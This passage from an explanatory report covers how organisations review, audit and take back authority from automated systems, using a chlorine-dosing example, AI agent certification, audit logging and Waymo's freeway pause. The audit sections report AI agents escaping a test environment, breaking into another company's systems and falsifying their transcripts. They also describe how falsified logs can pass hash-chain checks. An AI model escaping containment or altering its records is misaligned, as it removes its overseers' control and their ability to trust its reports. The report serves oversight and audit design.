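After a month of lower chlorine bills, staff may be inclined to explain away a bad setting as a one-off, so the waterworks has to choose sensible limits beforehand. Suppose it decides to pause the system after one unsafe setting in 60 days. If the software's true rate is one unsafe setting a year, there is a 15% chance of pausing a system that meets its target. If the true rate is one every ten days, the chance of a pause is 99.8%. The rule is a good one here because a needless pause means little more than some extra clicking.

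### Which changes need a new review

The procedure helps only if people recognize a change as one that needs it. Three sets of rules draw the line in different places:

| Rules | A change that needs review | A change that does not |
|---|---|---|
| US process safety management | Any change to a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, or to facilities that affect it | A "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification |
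| FDA rules for medical devices with a change plan | A significant change outside the approved plan | A change that the plan describes, made and tested as the plan requires |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance with the act's requirements, or a change of intended purpose | A change that the provider planned for in the first assessment |

The US rule, in force since 1992, covers plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals, including chlorine. Before making a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effects on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it. Removing the requirement for an operator's approval changes a procedure, so it would need this review even if the equipment stayed the same.

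The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review some changes to a medical device years before they happen, using a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a specified test. If the retrained software passes, the company can release it without a new application. The criteria are set before anyone has results to defend, but this approach works only for changes that the company can describe in advance.

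The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the act's requirements, which include human oversight, so removing an approval step could count as a substantial modification. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

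All three leave the first judgment largely to the company that wants the change. RTS 6 for trading algorithms and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 have a similar weakness, because someone must decide what counts as "material" or "substantial". The waterworks can leave less to judgment by requiring a review whenever someone changes the human check, the programs that receive the software's output, or any of the nine parts of the boundary.

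Small changes can still add up. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, and that the rule works for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The review recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft. The inspector general also recommended updating the rule, and lists that recommendation as open. At the waterworks, comparing the current boundary with the original one each year would show whether five modest increases have added up to a large one.

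### Certificates for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent may work. The paper defines five levels by the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at level 1, shares it as a collaborator at level 2, and gives advice as a consultant at level 3. At level 4 the user is an approver who is involved only to resolve obstacles and agree to important actions. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency off switch.

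To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests. The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, tools and environment. Giving the agent access to a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, perhaps through a faster process for minor updates.

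This is a sensible way to treat an expansion because a new tool triggers a review even if the agent's code stays the same. It would also let one company's agent check how independently another company's agent works before relying on it.

The proposed test fits the certificate less well. Evaluators first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeds at enough tasks. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. But an agent that can work alone may still stop to ask, and the levels are supposed to distinguish between what an agent can do alone and what it actually does alone. A certifying body would also need to test whether the agent asks when it should.

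A certificate also wouldn't show how much harm the agent can do, or whether the person approving its actions pays attention. According to the proposal itself, a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user approves everything with a click. For the waterworks, a certificate could support the request but not replace the hazard analysis.

### When acting is safer than warning

Some systems are much safer when they act than when they only warn. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither warnings nor automatic braking, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often.

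Cars with both systems were struck from behind 20% more often, perhaps because the braking gave the driver following them less time to react. A study that counted only the crashes the braking was meant to prevent would not have shown this increase.

The case is even clearer for a fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn and cannot respond to any warning. The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved an unconscious student pilot in Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

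In both systems the action is narrow, and the machine takes it when a person has little or no time left to act. The ground-collision system also waits until the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it. These results are strong evidence for letting a machine act under such conditions, but they provide little evidence about the dosing software, whose operators have two hours to act.

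### The case for ruling out full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out the last step even with good evidence for particular steps. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their scale of agents runs from models that have no influence on a program's next action to models that write and run new code. Below the top level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw.

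"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help with less effort, and favors semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. But it finds no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify the risks. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

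The paper sorts claims from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports by the values at stake, such as safety and privacy. It does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Automatic braking shows that handing over control can reduce risk, so the general claim that risk rises with autonomy is too strong. The braking example doesn't refute the narrower claim about full autonomy, because a braking system cannot invent new actions.

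The approval procedure gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' narrower claim. Engineers can't analyze the hazards of actions that nobody can list, and a clean record with code the agent has already written is weak evidence about the code it will write next. But they can still limit the agent's environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that even a level 5 agent may be justifiable in a closed setting where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

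Coding agents such as Claude Code already write and run new code every day, which puts them at the top of the scale. But Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy also requires that the code go "beyond predefined constraints", so the disagreement is largely about whether those constraints hold. They failed in Anthropic's security tests, where a wrongly connected environment let models reach real companies.

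Those who think evidence can justify every step can answer that this was a fault in the barrier, which engineers can find and fix. That answer is good when a failed barrier means a deleted file or a day of bad water that staff can hold back, but weaker when one failure would be catastrophic. To show with 95% confidence that such a failure happens less than once in ten million uses, an organization would need 30 million uses without one, and it could not safely collect that evidence by letting the system act.

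A ban avoids this problem but gives up any benefit, and it needs a clear line that people can enforce. EFF prefers a ban on armed police drones because of a similar concern that a narrow permission will widen. An expiring permission is a reasonable alternative for a system whose worst failure is tolerable. The waterworks' reviewer should refuse permission if the worst failure is intolerable and no tested limit prevents it, however good the system's record is.

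## Auditing a system in use and taking authority back

Suppose the reviewer has granted and renewed the limited release. The dosing software now makes changes of up to 0.02 mg/L by itself, and operators decide on larger ones. An audit compares what the software has done since then with what the waterworks permitted.

### What to record

For each proposal, the waterworks keeps enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened:

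| Item | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensors read 0.97 and 0.98 mg/L; the setting is 1.60; the past hour's changes total 0.08 | Enforcement layer, from its own readings |
| Proposal | 1.63 mg/L, from software version 12 | Dosing software |
| Boundary | Version 4 | Enforcement layer |
| Result of the check | Within the limits, but the step exceeds 0.02, so an operator must approve it | Enforcement layer |
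| Human decision | Operator 7 approved 1.63 after 40 seconds | Control-room computer |
| Outcome | The pump changed to 1.63 | The pump's local controller |

The version numbers matter because a setting allowed in May could be forbidden in June. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds to the list the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

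An auditor also needs a precise claim to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Operators approve the important changes" does not meet these requirements. A better version is "In June, an operator approved the exact setting for every change of more than 0.02 mg/L, as version 4 requires."

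One unapproved change disproves the statement that every change was approved, provided the approval log is complete. Confirming the statement is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every change. If a server failure erased one night's approvals, the auditor should report being unable to tell whether that night's changes were approved, and report the lost log as a separate fault.

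The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Zhao notes that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A July 2026 amendment moved the start of this requirement to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

### Who holds the record, and how to detect tampering

Neither the software nor the team that runs it should be able to edit the log. The waterworks could give the log to its water-quality department and protect it with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the waterworks would also send the latest one to an outside party each day.

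A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. They made the program that runs an agent write false logs in 28 runs, either leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence, and the hash chain verified all 28.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered logs. When Dai and colleagues changed each log in one place, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In another set of runs, comparing each log with a second record kept outside the agent's software caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

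The waterworks already has a second record, because the pump's controller logs every setting it receives. The auditor compares this log with the enforcement layer's log. A pump change missing from the enforcement layer's log suggests that a command bypassed the layer, and an approved change that never reached the pump suggests a failed connection.

The chlorine tank provides a third check. At an average dose of 1.5 mg/L and a flow of 400 cubic meters an hour, the pump uses 14.4 kilograms of chlorine a day. If the tank has lost 18 kilograms in a day, the logs don't account for all the chlorine.

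### Signs that the system's authority has grown

An expansion that nobody recorded as a change will not appear in a list of approved changes, but it often affects numbers that the waterworks can track:

| Sign | How to measure it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More actions at the limit | Refusals per day, and the share of the day the setting spends at 1.2 or 1.8 mg/L | The season has changed the river water |
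| Falling override rate | Share of proposals that operators reject | The software has improved |
| Shorter approval times | Median time, and the share of approvals under three seconds | The screen is clearer |
| New users of the output | Accounts and programs that read the output, compared with the inventory | A new program has replaced an old one |
| Exceptions that become routine | Requests to exceed the hourly limit, and the share the supervisor approves | The month was unusually stormy |
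| Raised thresholds | Numbers stored in the enforcement layer, compared with those the reviewer approved | The reviewer approved a change, but nobody updated the document |

Override rates and approval times are the hardest to interpret, because better software and inattentive operators can produce the same figures. Auditors can distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether operators catch them. Exceptions are easier to interpret: if the supervisor approves all 40 of a month's requests to exceed the hourly limit, the limit no longer restrains the software.

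*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes monitoring that compares an agent's behavior with a learned baseline and flags unusual sequences of actions. This catches sudden changes well, but slow changes can become part of a baseline that keeps updating. If exceptions rise by 10% a month, each month looks similar to the last, but after a year there are about three times as many. The waterworks should also compare each month with the first month after the review.

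Approval times are also data about employees. The auditor should report them by shift and leave out names, because operators who expect managers to rank them by speed may wait ten seconds before clicking without reading any more carefully.

### Thirty refusals a day

For months the enforcement layer refused about two proposals a day. One week in July, the number rose to 30 a day. The release allowed no more than three refusals a day, so on the first day of the rise the layer went back to requiring approval for every change. It still checked each proposal before an operator saw it, and the refusals continued while an auditor looked for the cause.

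All 30 refusals are for settings above 1.80 mg/L. They come one after another between 14:00 and 16:30, at one proposal every five minutes, so they form a single episode each afternoon. Throughout the episode, the pump is at 1.80 and both sensors read 0.90, below the software's target of 1.00.

The auditor considers four explanations:

| Explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An update changed the software | Run the recorded inputs through the previous version | The old version asks for the same increases |
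| Someone lowered the upper limit | Look up the boundary version in each entry | Version 4 throughout, with a limit of 1.80 |
| More chlorine is reacting in the river water | Test a sample by hand at 15:00; it should contain 0.90 | It contains 1.20 |
| A deposit makes both sensors read low | The same sample should contain more than 0.90 | It contains 1.20 |

The sensors are reading 0.30 mg/L too low. In the morning, when 0.50 mg/L of chlorine reacts, a setting of 1.80 is just enough to bring the reading to 1.00. On a warm afternoon 0.60 reacts, so the software sends a request for 1.90, which is above the limit.

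Staff could not have told the last two explanations apart from the log alone, because both produce the same sensor readings. Staff who assumed the river had changed might have raised the upper limit to 2.0. The software would then have set a dose of 1.90, when the right dose that afternoon was 1.60. If the sample had contained 0.90, a request for a higher limit would have been reasonable.

The auditor also finds that, as the deposit built up over weeks, the setting was at 1.80 for a growing share of each day. Tracking that share would have given an earlier warning than counting refusals.

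### Three kinds of auditor

The waterworks' own staff can do this audit, but they may be reluctant to report that a colleague neglected the sensors. Outsiders have less reason to withhold such a finding, but they usually see less of what happens at the waterworks.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, at any time | Weak, because auditor and project share an employer | Whatever management has granted |
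| Regulator's inspection | Whatever the law lets it demand, often on occasional visits | Usually strong, though it may rely on the company's data | Can restrict or withdraw a permit |
| Independent audit | Whatever the contract or law provides | Varies, since the company often chooses and pays the auditor | Usually none beyond publishing its findings |

An inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much the terms of an independent audit matter. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had seven agreed questions, which did not cover the effectiveness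 of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

The researchers could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, and they had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure. Most of the agents' transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and agents had falsified parts of some. There was so much text that the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They say this work was often unreliable. The AI agents doing the reading ran on a model that had taken part in the incident.

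METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected its drafting decisions. The report still contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and METR considers the company's openness a good precedent.

The researchers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they objected that the set was incomplete, they received more, ending with about 1,300, and substantially revised their report. An audit that ended after the first visit would have given a poorer account.

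All of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of large platforms a legal right to data, though the first auditors made little use of it.

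*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI companies also get incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. These documents would help an auditor find out who approved an expansion, which a transcript of the model's actions may not show. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices.

The value of more access depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, how much they could see and how many queries they could make. Seeing a classifier's internal workings helped less than more queries or a larger auditor in estimating whether the classifier treated two groups differently, but it was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer. The classifiers in both tests were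 small, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to commercial systems, but an auditor should choose its question before negotiating access.

### Taking authority back

The waterworks decides in advance what will trigger a withdrawal, how much authority the software will lose, and who can order it:

- **More than three refusals in a day.** The enforcement layer automatically requires approval for every change.
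- **A failed sensor condition.** The software stops proposing, and the operator sets the dose by hand.
- **An unexplained pump change.** The duty supervisor revokes the software's access to the pump until an engineer finds the cause.
- **Any doubt about the dose.** The operator on duty may stop the software without asking anyone.

Restoring authority should be harder than withdrawing it, because a mistaken restart could repeat the fault, while a mistaken stop creates some extra work. Any operator can stop the software, but only the independent reviewer can allow it to resume acting without approval.

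An organization can often withdraw only part of a system's authority. The waterworks could stop the software from changing the dose on its own at night, when the laboratory is closed, or let it raise the dose but not lower it. A company with several works could stop the software at the one with faulty sensors. The software can also go back to shadow mode, which produces evidence for deciding whether to restore its authority.

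Before stopping the software completely, staff should check the inventory for other people and programs that rely on its output. They should also keep an isolated copy of the version that failed. Shutting down a dangerous system is sensible, but it left researchers at OpenAI unable to test the model they most needed to understand.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's driverless cars lost some or all of their freeway access three times in 2026. The company had opened freeway rides to the public the previous November. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in six events, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.

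On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June the company's safety board ordered a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. The remedy was a software change and new operating procedures.

Waymo began restoring freeway rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In August, California also expanded Waymo's authority by approving a passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

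Three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars blocking traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said no injuries or collisions resulted.

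The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Service on city streets continued everywhere. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists.

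Waymo's safety figures support keeping the city service because, if they are right, replacing the cars with human drivers on city streets would injure more people. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over about that distance, it estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, or about three per million miles.

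The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for those companies.

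These figures have little bearing on the freeway ban, so the state was right to judge freeways separately. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Waymo says its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Even if they handled 9,999 of every 10,000 correctly, they would make about one mistake a day.

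Waymo's own committee acted within a day in May, faster than most regulators could. But its remedy didn't prevent a recurrence, and the DMV said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must now give the state sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. An outside body therefore decides when to restore the authority, as the waterworks' reviewer does.

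### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

Waymo could withdraw easily in several respects. It owns every car in the recall, so it could restrict them all itself. Passengers could still take slower routes through the city, and Waymo didn't need to find thousands of human drivers. Taking its cars off every road would have left customers without the service.

People can take over from an automated system only if they are available. YouTube's reviewers were unavailable in 2020, so the company accepted more wrongful removals. Meta would face a similar problem if it wanted to return from language models to human reviewers after its layoffs.

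The waterworks needs to cover 168 hours a week to keep one operator dosing by hand around the clock. That takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If automatic dosing has led the works to keep only two operators who can dose by hand, they can cover 80 of those hours. The manager would then have a strong reason to leave suspect software running while new operators train.

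Those who remain also need practice, because people who no longer carry out a task recover worse when the automation fails. Endsley and Kaber's experiment on this can't show how quickly a plant's operators lose skill over several years. The operators at Yokkaichi, where manual control is the only fallback for the two valves, may eventually provide better evidence.

A regular drill is a precaution that requires little downtime. If the waterworks doses by hand for one eight-hour shift a week, the software is out of use about 5% of the time, and each of five operators practices roughly every five weeks. The drills should include nights and weekends, when fewer colleagues are there to help. If an operator can't keep the dose within the agreed range, the works should require approval for every change on that operator's shifts until they can.
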